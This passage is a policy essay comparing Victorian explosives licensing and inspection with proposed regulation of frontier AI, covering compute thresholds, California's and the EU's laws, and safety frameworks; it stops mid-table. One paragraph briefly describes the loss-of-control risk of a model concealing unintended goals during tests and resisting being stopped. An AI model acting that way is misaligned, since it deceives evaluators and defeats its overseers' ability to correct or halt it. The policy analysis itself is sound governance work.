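# Licensing and inspection of explosives as a model for governing powerful AI

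## How Britain came to license explosives, and what is now asked of AI companies

The Explosives Act 1875 confined the making and storing of explosives in Britain to approved premises. It came into force on 1 January 1876. It limited how much each building could hold, gave government inspectors the right to enter factories by day or night, and provided for official inquiries into explosions. Parliament passed it after fifteen years of narrower laws that had left much of the trade unsupervised. According to Hooper's *History of Explosives Legislation*, later legislation has replaced most of the Act's text, but its basic principles remain in British law.

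Governments now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. A handful of companies build systems that are useful across the economy but might also help someone attack a power grid or grow a dangerous virus. Writers on AI governance usually look to nuclear power, medicines, aviation or steamboats for precedents. Few have examined explosives regulation in detail, so most of the comparison is new and critics have had little chance to test it.

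### A weapon that industry could not do without

Miners and quarrymen used gunpowder to break rock, railway contractors to blast tunnels, and armies to fire their guns. Parliament had long seen it as both an asset and a danger. The preamble to an Act of 1772, which Hooper quotes, describes gunpowder making as "necessary to be encouraged" for defence and commerce. The same Act barred makers from working more than 40 pounds of powder at a time under one pair of millstones.

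Military and civilian powder both went by canal because railways were reluctant to carry explosives, according to Camden Council's *Macclesfield Bridge Explosion*. In the South African War of 1899–1902, Boers who had learned to set charges in the mines used that skill against the railways that supplied the British army. The army had to rebuild 278 bridges, according to Standing Well Back's *Echoes of the Past*, which draws on a report by the officer who ran those railways. In Britain itself, a bomb went off in the left-luggage office at Victoria Station in London in February 1884, and a railway worker found another, unexploded, at Charing Cross, according to Berfrois' *Her Majesty’s Inspector of Explosives and the Dynamite Rascals*.

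Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal. It burns very fast, and in a closed space the hot gas bursts the container. It was the only explosive in use before 1846, according to *Explosives in the United Kingdom during the Middle Part of the Nineteenth Century* (Child, 1982). Nearly all the explosives that competed with it appeared in the next thirty years.

Guncotton is cotton steeped in strong nitric and sulphuric acid and then washed. Nitroglycerine is an oily liquid made by treating glycerine with the same acids. Both are high explosives, which means they detonate. A shock wave runs through the whole mass almost at once and shatters what is around it, whereas gunpowder burns from grain to grain and pushes what is around it. Late in 1866 the Swedish inventor Alfred Nobel found that kieselguhr, a porous earth, would soak up nitroglycerine and turn it into a solid that was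 much safer to handle, which he named dynamite.

Powder mills mostly took precautions against sparks, such as using copper tools and banning matches. These did little to prevent accidents with guncotton, which could break down and catch fire by itself if the maker left traces of acid in it, or with liquid nitroglycerine, which a knock could set off. Child describes how many European countries virtually banned nitroglycerine after a series of serious and apparently spontaneous explosions. A limit set in pounds of gunpowder was also of little use for a material that did far more damage per pound.

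### The Acts of 1860 and 1869

In 1859 an explosion at a Birmingham factory that made ammunition and percussion caps (the small metal caps that fire a gun) killed 21 people. The existing law dated from 1772 and had no rules for making either product. Parliament responded with the Gunpowder Act 1860. The *History of Gunpowder Legislation in the United Kingdom* summarises its clauses. Makers could work only at existing mills or in licensed places, and the Act limited the powder in each mill and set distances between buildings. A dealer could keep up to 200 pounds of powder, and anyone else up to 50. Justices of the peace, the unpaid local magistrates, granted the licences.

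On paper this looks much like the law of 1875. An official report of the early 1870s, reproduced in the same compilation, explains why the earlier Act failed in practice. Soon after it passed, government lawyers advised that magistrates could not put a time limit on a licence. London magistrates had been granting twelve-month licences, apparently without legal authority. Nobody could suspend or revoke a licence either, so, in the report's words, "a place once licensed is always licensed", even if public safety later required the factory to move. The Home Secretary could authorise someone to inspect, but no officer had a duty to enforce the Act.

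Some of the Act's rules were too loose and others had become too strict to obey, evidently because nobody had revised them. The Act forbade anyone to fill a cartridge within 100 yards of an inhabited house. That hardly mattered in 1860, when few sportsmen owned the breech-loading guns that take ready-made cartridges. A decade later, gunmakers in town routinely filled cartridges for their customers, and they ignored the rule until a court fined one of them in May 1871 for doing it in his back shop off St James's Street. The report argues that full enforcement would have destroyed the whole trade.

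An early warning came on 1 October 1864 at Erith, on the Thames below London, when two barges blew up while men were loading them with gunpowder. The store beside them then exploded too. Standing Well Back puts the powder at about 50 tonnes and the dead at ten. An army engineer who toured the neighbouring magazines (buildings used only for storing explosives) found one with its door open and nobody in charge, a few feet from a public path. A man walked past smoking a pipe, and Hooper quotes the engineer's remark that boys were in the habit of selling matches from door to door.

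The Home Secretary then sent Lieutenant Colonel Boxer, who ran the army's ammunition laboratory, to inspect mills and magazines around the country. Boxer concluded that no firm could reasonably be expected to pay for extra precautions unless the law made its competitors pay for them too. In May 1865 a minister told the Commons that a Bill was in preparation, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record, but Parliament did not pass the Explosives Act until 1875.

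Parliament acted sooner on nitroglycerine. An Act of 1866 required senders to mark it as dangerous and to warn whoever carried it. After more deaths, the Nitro-glycerine Act 1869 banned imports and made it an offence to manufacture, sell, carry or possess the substance without a licence from the Home Secretary. This gave central government a power that the magistrates lacked. In January 1873 the Home Office used it to end every licence to store, sell, use or transport nitroglycerine preparations, with a single notice in The Gazette, the official journal, and told the holders to apply again.

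But the 1869 Act dealt with one substance and its compounds, and its sponsors had meant it to last a year. The clause that would have ended it fell out in committee, perhaps by accident. By May 1873 employers of more than 100,000 people were petitioning for an inquiry, and Staveley Hill, the MP who took up their case in a debate that Hansard records, said the Act had handed guncotton a monopoly over dynamite. He went further and accused Frederick Abel, the War Office chemist, of having steered the government towards guncotton while he held a patent on it. (The guncotton works at Stowmarket had itself exploded in 1871.)

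The Home Secretary, Henry Bruce, denied the charge and said he had relied on a different chemist. Another minister said that Abel had since given up the patent and drew no royalty, but agreed that government officers should not hold such patents. The 1875 Act later barred anyone with a patent or a trading interest in explosives from serving as an inspector.

Enforcement of the older law stayed local to the end. In June 1873 an MP asked what the government would do about gunpowder shipments that endangered Edinburgh and Leith. Bruce had passed an expert report on the matter to the harbour commissioners. According to Hansard, he replied that if carriers were breaking the Gunpowder Act, it was for the local authorities to act.

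### Regent's Park and the Act of 1875

Just before five in the morning on 2 October 1874, a steam tug was towing a string of boats along the Regent's Canal in north London. One of them, the *Tilbury*, carried some barrels of benzoline, a light petroleum spirit, and about five tons of gunpowder for blasting near Nottingham. According to a press report reproduced on the Victorian Web, gunpowder and petroleum were commonly sent in the same barge. Benzoline vapour ignited in the cabin, which had an open fire and a lamp. The flames spread to the hold, and the *Tilbury* blew up under Macclesfield Bridge.

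The explosion killed the three men on board and demolished the bridge. Part of the boat's keel went through the roof of a house 300 yards away and landed in the basement (Holland, 2002, *Blow-up Bridge*). The first newspaper reports gave four dead, a figure repeated in Heard (2022), but the inquest settled on three. The canal runs through a cutting there, which sent much of the force upwards. The same cargo could have done far more harm if it had exploded half an hour earlier or later, or in the tunnel under Islington. The Spectator reported that the inquest jury found the Grand Junction Canal Company guilty of gross negligence and called the existing laws "entirely inadequate to secure the public safety".

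Parliament was already working on explosives law before the Regent's Park explosion, though popular accounts often treat the 1875 Act as the product of that one event. Hansard records that the Commons appointed a select committee on the subject in April 1874, nearly six months before the explosion, and that the new Home Secretary, Richard Cross, said he had based most of his Bill on its report. Camden Council says the explosion "accelerated" the legislation, which is about right. The explosion was not unusually deadly. Introducing the Bill in the Lords, Earl Beauchamp cited 64 serious accidents and 129 deaths in England and Wales between 1868 and 1870, according to Hansard. But Regent's Park involved three deaths and a wrecked bridge in a respectable part of London, which probably did more to hurry Parliament than the steady deaths in mills and mines.

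The 1875 Act (*Explosives Act, 1875*, Irish Statute Book) regulated gunpowder by controlling where it was made and kept. It could be made only at a factory that was already lawful or newly licensed, on pain of a fine of up to £100 a day. Each new licence fixed the boundaries of the site, its distance from other buildings, and the most powder and workers that each building could hold. General rules for every factory and magazine required, for example, clothes without pockets and repair tools of wood or soft metal. The occupier of each site also wrote special rules for its workers, which the Home Secretary had to approve and could change. Duties were lighter for smaller holdings. A mine or quarry could keep up to two tons of gunpowder with a local licence, a shopkeeper had only to register, and a private person could keep 30 pounds of gunpowder without telling anyone. Government inspectors,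 led by Vivian Majendie, could enter the works and inquire into accidents, while local authorities policed the shops and small stores but had no right to enter the large factories. For explosives other than gunpowder, Parliament left most of the detail to the Home Secretary, who could write new rules as new substances appeared.

When Cross presented the Bill in February 1875, an MP asked whether it covered petroleum, the substance whose vapour had set off the *Tilbury*. According to Hansard, Cross said it did not, and that he planned to extend an expiring Act on petroleum for perhaps two years. Petroleum therefore stayed under a separate, temporary law.

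### Frontier models, and four ways to regulate

The AI models that now worry governments are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. In training, computers adjust these weights gradually as they process enormous amounts of text and other data. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model or copy it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The same general-purpose model can write software, explain a chemistry paper, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and its developer doesn't have to build in each ability separately.

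Three possible harms from AI concern governments most: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. A model that can guide a biologist through a difficult experiment might also guide someone who wants to make a weapon from a pathogen. Blasting powder posed the same problem, because the ability that made it useful also made it dangerous. The fear about loss of control is that a model working by itself will pursue something its developers never intended, conceal this during tests, and resist when they try to stop it. Researchers disagree about how likely the extreme versions of this are. Gunpowder poses no similar risk, because it behaves the same way whether or not it is being inspected.

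A government that wants to reduce such risks has several methods to choose from, and Britain used most of them on explosives in the 1870s. Licensing means a person needs permission before starting. The authority examines the proposal, may refuse it or attach terms, and can punish anyone who goes ahead anyway. Under registration, officials only need to know who holds the dangerous thing and where. Cross defended registration for shopkeepers on that ground, and said the government did not want to burden them further. Disclosure means telling other people about a danger so they can act on it, as the 1866 Act required of anyone who sent nitroglycerine by carrier. Liability leaves people free to act and makes them pay afterwards for any harm they cause.

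Liability had its defenders even then. In May 1875, with the explosives Bill almost through Parliament, the Court of Common Pleas held the canal company liable for the damage at Regent's Park. "Nothing will make carrying Companies careful except fines," The Spectator commented, and there was some evidence for this. Within a fortnight of the explosion the company had stopped carrying gunpowder, although powder paid double the normal freight. Holland attributes this to the compensation claims the company expected. But the same item in The Spectator remarks that the company sometimes carried cargoes that "might destroy half London", and no canal company could have paid for that much damage. The threat of damages stops working once the harm exceeds what the firm is worth, and the worst harms from AI would be well beyond that point.

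Legislators have so far relied mostly on disclosure to regulate frontier developers. California requires the largest ones to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The European Union also requires developers to notify regulators of the most powerful models and to reduce the risks those models pose. Proposals for licences, compulsory outside testing and resident inspectors would go further, bringing AI regulation closer to Victorian Britain's controls on explosives.

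An explosives magazine stands on one site, where an inspector can weigh its contents. Model weights are harder to control because they are a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original, and the file's size is a poor guide to what the model can do. But training a frontier model takes huge data centres that very few companies can afford, so its makers are much easier to find than a gunmaker filling cartridges in a back shop. Which parts of the explosives regime would also work for AI, and which worked only because gunpowder is heavy and has to be kept in a building?

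## Deciding what the law covers

A law that requires licences has to say which things need one. This is difficult for explosives, because many ordinary substances explode in the right conditions. *Dictionary of Explosives* (1895), by the government inspectors Cundill and Thomson, describes a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen as, weight for weight, one of the most powerful explosives known. Even water can burst a boiler. Coal gas, which lit streets and houses all over Victorian Britain, explodes when mixed with air, so a law covering everything capable of exploding would have applied to many ordinary homes.

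Parliament defined explosives with a list and a test of purpose. Section 3 of the 1875 Act, in the Irish Statute Book's text, lists gunpowder, nitroglycerine, dynamite, guncotton, blasting powders, coloured fires and fulminates (the very sensitive metal salts used in percussion caps). It also covers any other substance, similar or not, that is used or made "with a view to produce a practical effect by explosion" or to make a firework. Finished articles such as cartridges, fuzes and railway fog signals count as explosives too.

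The purpose test left out boilers and gas pipes but covered explosives that nobody had yet invented, so a manufacturer could not get round the Act with a new recipe or a new name. This mattered because chemists kept inventing explosives. Cundill and Thomson's list of those that people had used or proposed fills more than 170 pages, although many of them were useless in practice.

Some products were hard to classify under the law's wording. The chemist Hermann Sprengel patented explosives whose ingredients were harmless until the user mixed them, at or just before the time of use. On a plain reading of section 3, the separate ingredients were not explosives but the mixture was, so whoever mixed them was manufacturing an explosive.

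The more serious gap concerned substances that people made for other purposes but that could still explode. Under Section 104, the government could declare a "specially dangerous" substance an explosive by Order in Council (a decree in the monarch's name that needs no new Act). The danger could lie in the substance or in some step of making it, and the Order could include exceptions. One such Order, printed in The Gazette, covered acetylene gas in certain forms and moved the burden of proof to the trade, since the Home Secretary could exempt any form that someone showed him was not explosive.

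### Picric acid, the dye that exploded

Picric acid is a bright yellow crystal made by treating phenol with nitric acid. Dyers bought it for calico and carpets. According to Cundill and Thomson, people did not usually think of it as an explosive, and it did not usually behave like one. Someone had once burned 1,500 pounds of it without an explosion. In 1885 the French inventor Turpin patented it as a filling for shells, so whether the same powder was an explosive or a dye depended on whether it was going to a gun factory or a calico printer.

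On 22 June 1887 an accidental fire broke out at the chemical works of Roberts, Dale & Co. in Cornbrook, Manchester. Picric acid reacts with many metal compounds, including lime and lead oxide, to form salts called picrates. Heat speeds up the reaction and then detonates the picrates, which set off any pure picric acid nearby. Cundill and Thomson had no doubt that this happened at Cornbrook. The explosion left two craters, the larger 30 feet long and 8 feet deep, and an army engineer estimated its force as equal to about 500 pounds of guncotton. A telegram in Papers Past's *Acid Works Explosion* reported broken windows for miles around.

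Later experiments showed that five grains of mercury fulminate, about a third of a gram, could detonate picric acid, and that the detonation spread to acid containing 14 per cent water. The earlier bonfire had been misleading because it showed only that picric acid could burn harmlessly by itself, not what would happen in a burning chemical works with lead and lime on the shelves.

The government responded with an Order on 29 December 1887. It brought the making and storing of picric acid under the Act, with exceptions for acid in solution and for acid in a building that held nothing else and kept it away from flames, detonators and the compounds that form picrates. The picrates themselves came under the whole Act. A dye maker could therefore stay outside the law by arranging the works sensibly, which is a neat way to regulate a substance that is dangerous only in bad company. (Cundill and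 Thomson attribute the Order to section 43, a power to ban or restrict especially dangerous explosives. Its successor, *Order in Council (No. 26) (Picric Acid, Picrates, etc.)* (1926), relies on section 104.)

The distinction between dye and explosive did not last. In March 1905 a new Order in The Gazette stated that picric acid made for other purposes fell outside section 3, but covered it anyway, "for whatever purpose used or manufactured". The Order exempted acid mixed with at least half its weight of water, and up to 2,000 pounds of acid in one place if the owner packed it properly and kept it away from a list of metals and oxides. The second exemption ended in June 1917 (Hansard, 1917), so settling the law on this one chemical took thirty years and several Orders.

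Section 104 was an effective way to add a substance to the law, but somebody first had to know that the substance was dangerous, and people often found that out from an explosion. At a 1927 inquest reported in Papers Past, an expert described a compound that had never been used as an explosive, though it was chemically about two-thirds of the way to picric acid. A juryman asked whether this was an explosive discovered by accident, and the expert was inclined to agree.

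### Ammonium nitrate

Ammonium nitrate is a much harder case, because farmers spread millions of tonnes of it every year. It supplies its own oxygen, so fire, confinement or contamination can make a large heap detonate. Miners mix it with about 6 per cent fuel oil to make one of the world's most common blasting explosives. A law that defines explosives by their purpose covers this mixture but not ammonium nitrate sold as fertiliser.

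| Place and date | Quantity | Deaths | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppau, Germany, 21 September 1921 | About 450 tonnes exploded, from a store of about 4,500 | 500 to 600 | Fertiliser, a blend with ammonium sulphate |
| Texas City, United States, 16–17 April 1947 | About 2,100 tonnes on one ship and nearly 900 on another | At least 581 | Fertiliser, in bags labelled as such |
| West, Texas, 17 April 2013 | About 27 tonnes exploded | 15 | Outside the two main federal rules on chemical accidents |
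| Beirut, Lebanon, 4 August 2020 | 2,750 tonnes officially in store, of which perhaps a fifth exploded | About 220 | Apparently restricted as a material for making explosives |

At BASF's chemical works in Oppau, the fertiliser set hard in its silo, and workers broke it up with small explosive charges, as they had done thousands of times before. Tests had persuaded the company that a blend with so little nitrate could not detonate, and the blend's legal status reflected that belief. Investigators later suspected that some parts of the heap contained more nitrate than others.

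The cargo at Texas City came from government ordnance plants that had switched from making munitions to making fertiliser for countries recovering from the war. The bags had no warning that the fertiliser could explode. When the victims sued, the Supreme Court held in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953) that the government was not liable, because officials had discretion over the disputed decisions.

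By 2013 the danger of ammonium nitrate was well known, but it was on neither of the lists of chemicals that brought a site under the main federal accident-prevention rules, one list to protect workers and the other to protect neighbours. The fertiliser depot in West, Texas, which exploded that year, had filed a risk plan for its ammonia tank because ammonia was on the list. Fifteen people died there, twelve of whom had gone to help with the fire.

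In Beirut, by contrast, the legal definition probably did cover the cargo. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that the cargo's high nitrogen content brought it under Lebanon's weapons law, which required official permission to import it. Officials wrote to one another about the danger for six years while the cargo stayed in a port warehouse.

No government could easily regulate every farm store that holds ammonium nitrate as a powder magazine, so the international transport rules classify the substance by its composition. With no more than 0.2 per cent combustible material it is an oxidiser, and with more than that it is an explosive. Many countries also control who may buy it. These rules are reasonable, but the classification describes the product as it leaves the factory, and the explosions at Oppau, and probably at West, depended on what happened to it afterwards. Picric acid was easier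 to bring under the explosives law because it had few makers and a dyer could comply by wetting it.

### Exemptions for chemists, householders and the Crown

The 1875 Act also allowed some research without permission, even on substances that were plainly explosives. Anyone could make a "small quantity" of gunpowder for a chemical experiment, so long as it was not for practical use or sale. Parliament never put a figure on "small". Under section 45, a licensed explosives factory could make a new explosive similar to its licensed one, on a small scale and purely for trial. It had to tell the Home Secretary as soon as it had done so, and most of the Act's safety rules still applied.

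The private allowance of 30 pounds was for gunpowder. For other explosives the government set the amount by Order. In 1883 it began requiring private people to have a certificate from the chief of police for some of these explosives, so the exemption depended on the person and the purpose as well as the quantity. The form of certificate in The Gazette describes the holder as a "fit person", gives the purpose, and allows ten pounds of explosive and a hundred detonators.

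The Act's widest exemption, in Section 97, was for any factory, magazine or explosive under the control of a government department or "otherwise held for the service of the Crown". This exemption applied even in peacetime. After an explosion at a factory in Slades Green, Kent, in February 1924, a minister told the Commons that the Act did not apply there because the government's Disposals Commission controlled the site (Hansard, 1924).

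### Silvertown

The explosion at Silvertown in east London is the obvious test of these exemptions. On 19 January 1917 a fire at a chemical works set off about 50 tonnes of TNT, killing 73 people and injuring more than 400. Brunner Mond, a private company, owned the works and had made caustic soda there until 1912. In 1915 the government needed TNT for shells and pressed the company to purify it in the idle plant. The company objected that the district was too crowded, but gave way. *The Silvertown Explosion*, from The History of London, reports that the plant purified 70 tons a week some 200 yards from dense rows of workers' houses.

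The plant was probably exempt because of an earlier decision about TNT, not because section 97 covered it as war work. TNT is harder to set off than gunpowder. In April 1910 the government gave notice in The Gazette of an Order that would exempt TNT, on conditions, from counting as an explosive, and the Order followed in June. A factory that made shell filling for the army therefore did not need the licence that a gunpowder mill needed.

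Evidence from another wartime factory supports this reading. Like Silvertown, the Low Moor works near Bradford belonged to a private company and supplied the army, but its product was picric acid. It held licences under the 1875 Act throughout, and the chief government inspector investigated when it blew up in August 1916. Silvertown was outside the Act because of the chemical it handled, since war work for the state did not by itself exempt a private factory.

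According to The Conversation's *A century on*, a TNT explosion at Ardeer in Scotland in 1915 led a committee to recommend ending the exemption, but the government did nothing. Three weeks before the Silvertown explosion, a government safety inspection found TNT lying on the floor. The building contained metal tools and had no rule against grit, though the general rules had forbidden metal tools and grit in every gunpowder factory since 1876.

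A minister later told the Commons that the emergency had forced the government to use whatever premises it could find, and that some were "unavoidably in centres of population" (Hansard, 1917). The exemption remained in force after the Silvertown explosion. It was revoked by an Order of 22 August 1917 in The Gazette, only after another TNT explosion killed more than 40 people at Hooley Hill, near Manchester.

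A licence might not have prevented the Silvertown explosion. Low Moor was licensed, and an explosion there killed 38 people. *The Low Moor Explosion* (Blackwell, 1987) found that one of the factory's magazines had held more than twice the picric acid the licence allowed. The inquest jury thought that iron picrate on worn metal drums had probably started the fire, through much the same chemistry as at Cornbrook 29 years earlier. At Silvertown, an official facing a shortage of shells decided to purify TNT on the site. But a licence application would at least have gone to the Home Secretary with a plan of the site and its distance from other buildings, and the local authority would have had to hear objections.

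### What counts as a frontier model

Section 3's test of purpose would cover almost no AI model, because any ability to help with an attack is a by-product of general training. Developers are in the same legal position as Roberts, Dale & Co. was with its yellow dye. Legislators have therefore defined the models they want to regulate by the computation used to train them, by the developer's money, or by what the model can do.

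Most laws on powerful AI start with the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and counts the developer's later fine-tuning as well as the original training. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. Ten thousand of them would take about a month to reach the European threshold and nearly ten months to reach the Californian one. Renting them at two dollars per chip per hour would cost about $14 million and $140 million respectively.

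The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows how much compute it will use before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips, whereas a model can only be tested for danger later. The threshold also leaves out nearly every university and small company without any argument about their intentions.

Its weakness is that computation is only an input. A common estimate of training compute is

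C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights that the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek published both figures for its V3 model in December 2024: 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it had built on V3, and which roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available, on several tests of mathematics and coding. The extra training for R1 was small by comparison.

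Gavin Newsom, California's governor, made this objection when he vetoed an earlier bill in September 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. A year later he signed the current law, which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties. New York's legislature tried to close part of the gap in June 2025 with a bill that also covered distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger one, if the computation cost more than $5 million. New York's governor signed it that December after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law.

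Some of the thresholds have changed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set thresholds of 10^26 for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Executive Order 14409 has since added another label, the "covered frontier model". The European Commission can change its own threshold without new legislation, but its guidelines of July 2025 kept it at 10^25. The guidelines also treat anyone who modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Section 105 of the 1875 Act was stricter, treating anyone who remade, altered or repaired an explosive as a manufacturer, however little work it took.

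California adds a revenue test. Any company that trains a model above the compute threshold has some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full safety framework, which explains how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Revenue is easy to audit, and a large company can afford the paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build safe superintelligent AI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. A test based on spending would be more likely to cover such a company, though it would still miss an efficient developer, and falling prices would weaken it every year.

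Measured capability is closest to what legislators care about, and it is formally the European Union's main test. The test is whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and crossing the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that they do. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. This closely resembles the explosives law, where section 104 can bring a substance in and the acetylene Order's exemption can take it out. California has no equivalent. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them.

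One difficulty with relying on capability is that the European test is relative. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may no longer match the best models, but it is just as useful to a criminal as it was then. If Parliament had defined an explosive in 1875 as anything as strong as dynamite, gunpowder would have been legal to make anywhere. A fixed standard, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a particular kind of weapon, would avoid this problem.

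A reassuring test may show only that the testers did not find the conditions that reveal the danger. Picric acid burned without exploding until it touched lead oxide, and the fertilizer heap at Oppau survived thousands of blasts before it exploded. A model that fails a dangerous task in the laboratory may succeed once someone fine-tunes it or gives it better tools. This seems a good reason to keep a crude compute threshold for deciding who is subject to oversight, and to use capability tests more readily to add models to the regulated list than to remove them.

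The European AI Act may not cover some models that a company uses only internally. The 1875 Act applied when someone made or kept an explosive, whether or not anyone sold it. The European Act is mainly a law about products, and its duties depend on a model reaching the market. Its preamble suggests that a model used only for a company's own internal processes may fall outside the Act if no product or service depends on it and it does not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore use its most capable model privately for months, to write code or do research, without clearly coming under the Act. California's law is closer to the 1875 Act because its duties begin with training, and large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Section 45 of the 1875 Act suggests a workable compromise for experiments, in which a company already under supervision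 may try something new but must tell the government at once.

Both laws make exceptions for the state. The European Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, including private contractors. If a model also has civilian customers, the Act covers its civilian use. California's law still covers the company, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Some exemption is probably unavoidable, since no defence ministry will let a civilian regulator decide what weapons it may have. Britain's wartime practice suggests that the exemption should be narrow. The factory at Low Moor supplied the army with explosives under the oversight of a civilian inspector, and the same arrangement would suit a company that trains models for both the public and the armed forces.

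## Granting a licence and fixing its terms

Anyone who wanted to open a gunpowder factory under the 1875 Act began by drafting the licence. Section 6, in the Irish Statute Book's text, required the applicant to send the Home Secretary the terms he proposed to work under, with a plan of the site drawn to scale. The plan counted as part of the licence, so putting a building in the wrong place breached it. It made sense to give the applicant this work because he knew the site and wanted the permission, and his draft gave officials a definite proposal to criticise.

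The Home Secretary could reject the application or approve the draft, with or without changes. Section 6 lists no grounds for refusal and does not require him to give reasons for refusing. His approval only allowed the applicant to ask the local authority to agree to the site.

Under section 7 the applicant had to advertise the local hearing at least a month ahead. Objectors had to write to the clerk and to the applicant at least seven clear days before the hearing, giving their names, addresses, occupations and reasons. The applicant also had to notify any town sanitary authority or harbour authority within a mile of the site. The local authority could then refuse, agree, or agree on condition that the applicant took further precautions. If it thought an objection frivolous, it could make the objector pay the costs.

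Section 8 let a disappointed applicant appeal to the Home Secretary, who could overrule the local authority after reading its reasons. Objectors had no such appeal, so the neighbours of a proposed factory had a right to speak but no veto.

The licence came into force only when the Home Secretary was satisfied that the works were complete enough, and matched the licence closely enough, to be fit for use. Under section 9, the occupier then had to keep to the licence's terms. A breach could cost £50 for a first offence and £100 for a later one, plus £50 a day and the loss of the powder. In an emergency the occupier could move one process into a building meant for another, but had to tell a government inspector if this went on for more than 28 days.

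Larger changes, such as a new building or a bigger site, needed an amending licence. Under section 12 the Home Secretary, acting alone, could grant one if the change would not materially increase the danger to the public, bring dangerous buildings closer to the neighbours, or raise the amount of powder stored. Otherwise the applicant had to go through the whole procedure again, including the hearing.

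A factory licence had no expiry date. It stayed with the site when the business changed hands, and it lapsed only if the works stood idle for two years (five, if the occupier gave notice of wanting to keep it) or were used for an unauthorised purpose. Sections 6 to 14 gave the Home Secretary no power to cancel a factory's licence at will or to tighten its terms against the occupier's wishes, which is surprising because the official report of the early 1870s had complained that a place once licensed was always licensed. The owner of a mine's powder store, by contrast, had to renew the licence every year. Parliament may have thought that nobody would build a powder mill if its licence might soon end. It did let the Home Secretary tighten safety through the special rules.

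### Factories that already existed

Powder mills already at work needed a continuing certificate, which served as their licence. Section 14 gave occupiers three months from the start of the Act to apply. The Home Secretary had to grant the certificate, however badly built the mill was and however close the nearest houses were. The certificate recorded the existing buildings and set the maximum amount of powder the magazines were allowed to hold. Any limit set by an earlier law or licence continued; otherwise, the limit was the magazine's capacity on 1 January 1875. A schedule to the Act added some standard conditions.

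That date fell before Cross presented the Bill, so an owner who read about the Bill in the newspapers gained nothing by building a bigger magazine. An unfinished factory qualified only if its owner had obtained a licence before 25 February 1875.

Existing factories had another privilege. They needed the Home Secretary's approval to change their buildings or their terms, but never the local authority's, so their neighbours got no hearing. Parliament let the old factories stay where they were, and in exchange it obtained a record and a quantity limit for every factory. This was probably the only practical way to begin, but it meant that the lightest scrutiny went to sites that nobody had chosen with the new law in mind.

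A licensing law for AI would also have to deal with models and data centres already in use. A cut-off date in the past would again make sense, because it would stop developers from rushing a training run to beat the law. A continuing certificate would suit a data centre, or a model that its developer keeps on its own servers. It would do little about a model whose weights the developer has already published, because anyone may have a copy and there is no single occupier to hold to the terms.

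### General rules and special rules

The licence dealt mainly with buildings, processes and quantities. Section 10 set thirteen general rules for daily work in every gunpowder factory and magazine. Workers had to sift the ingredients before mixing them, move finished powder away promptly, and wash out a building before anyone repaired it. Nobody under sixteen could enter a dangerous building without an adult. Each dangerous building had to display the amount of powder allowed inside, the general rules and the relevant parts of the licence, so workers could see whether the foreman was breaking the law.

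Parliament could write such rules because people had been making gunpowder for centuries and knew a good deal about what set it off. AI developers have much less experience to draw on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young" in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). General rules on who may copy a model's weights, or how soon a company must report an incident, already look feasible, but a detailed rule on how to train a model not to deceive people would be largely guesswork.

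Under section 11, each occupier wrote special rules for matters that varied from site to site. The general rules banned smoking, for example, except where the special rules allowed it. The Home Secretary had to approve the special rules and any later change to them. A worker who broke a special rule risked a penalty of up to 40 shillings.

The Home Secretary could also demand a change to the occupier's rules. If the occupier did not make a satisfactory change within three months, the Home Secretary could write the new rule himself, and it had the same force as one the occupier had written. An occupier who thought the demand unreasonable could take it to arbitration.

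California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also has each large developer write its own safety framework. The framework must cover the protection of unreleased model weights and the developer's internal use of its own models, and the developer must follow what it has published. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new version, with its reasons, within thirty days of any material change.

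But no official has to approve the framework. California's Attorney General can sue a company that fails to publish a framework or breaks its own, but cannot order it to write a stronger one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue at which the duty begins. A developer can therefore comply by following a weak framework, and can weaken it further if it explains why. Only new legislation could require a stronger one. The European AI Act comes closer to section 11, because Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

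California's law has one advantage over the 1875 Act. Anyone can read and criticise a safety framework, whereas a powder factory had to display its special rules only in its own buildings. A law could require publication and also give the regulator the power to demand changes. Three months would be a long time to wait for an AI company to comply, but the rest of the procedure does not depend on the properties of gunpowder.

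### A draft licence for a training site

The table lists the items that section 6 required in a draft factory licence and gives the nearest equivalent of each for a site that trains frontier models. The AI entries are illustrative and do not come from any law or published proposal.

| Item in the draft factory licence | Nearest equivalent for a training site | Match |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Boundaries of the site | The data halls, networks and cloud accounts that the weights must not leave | Good |
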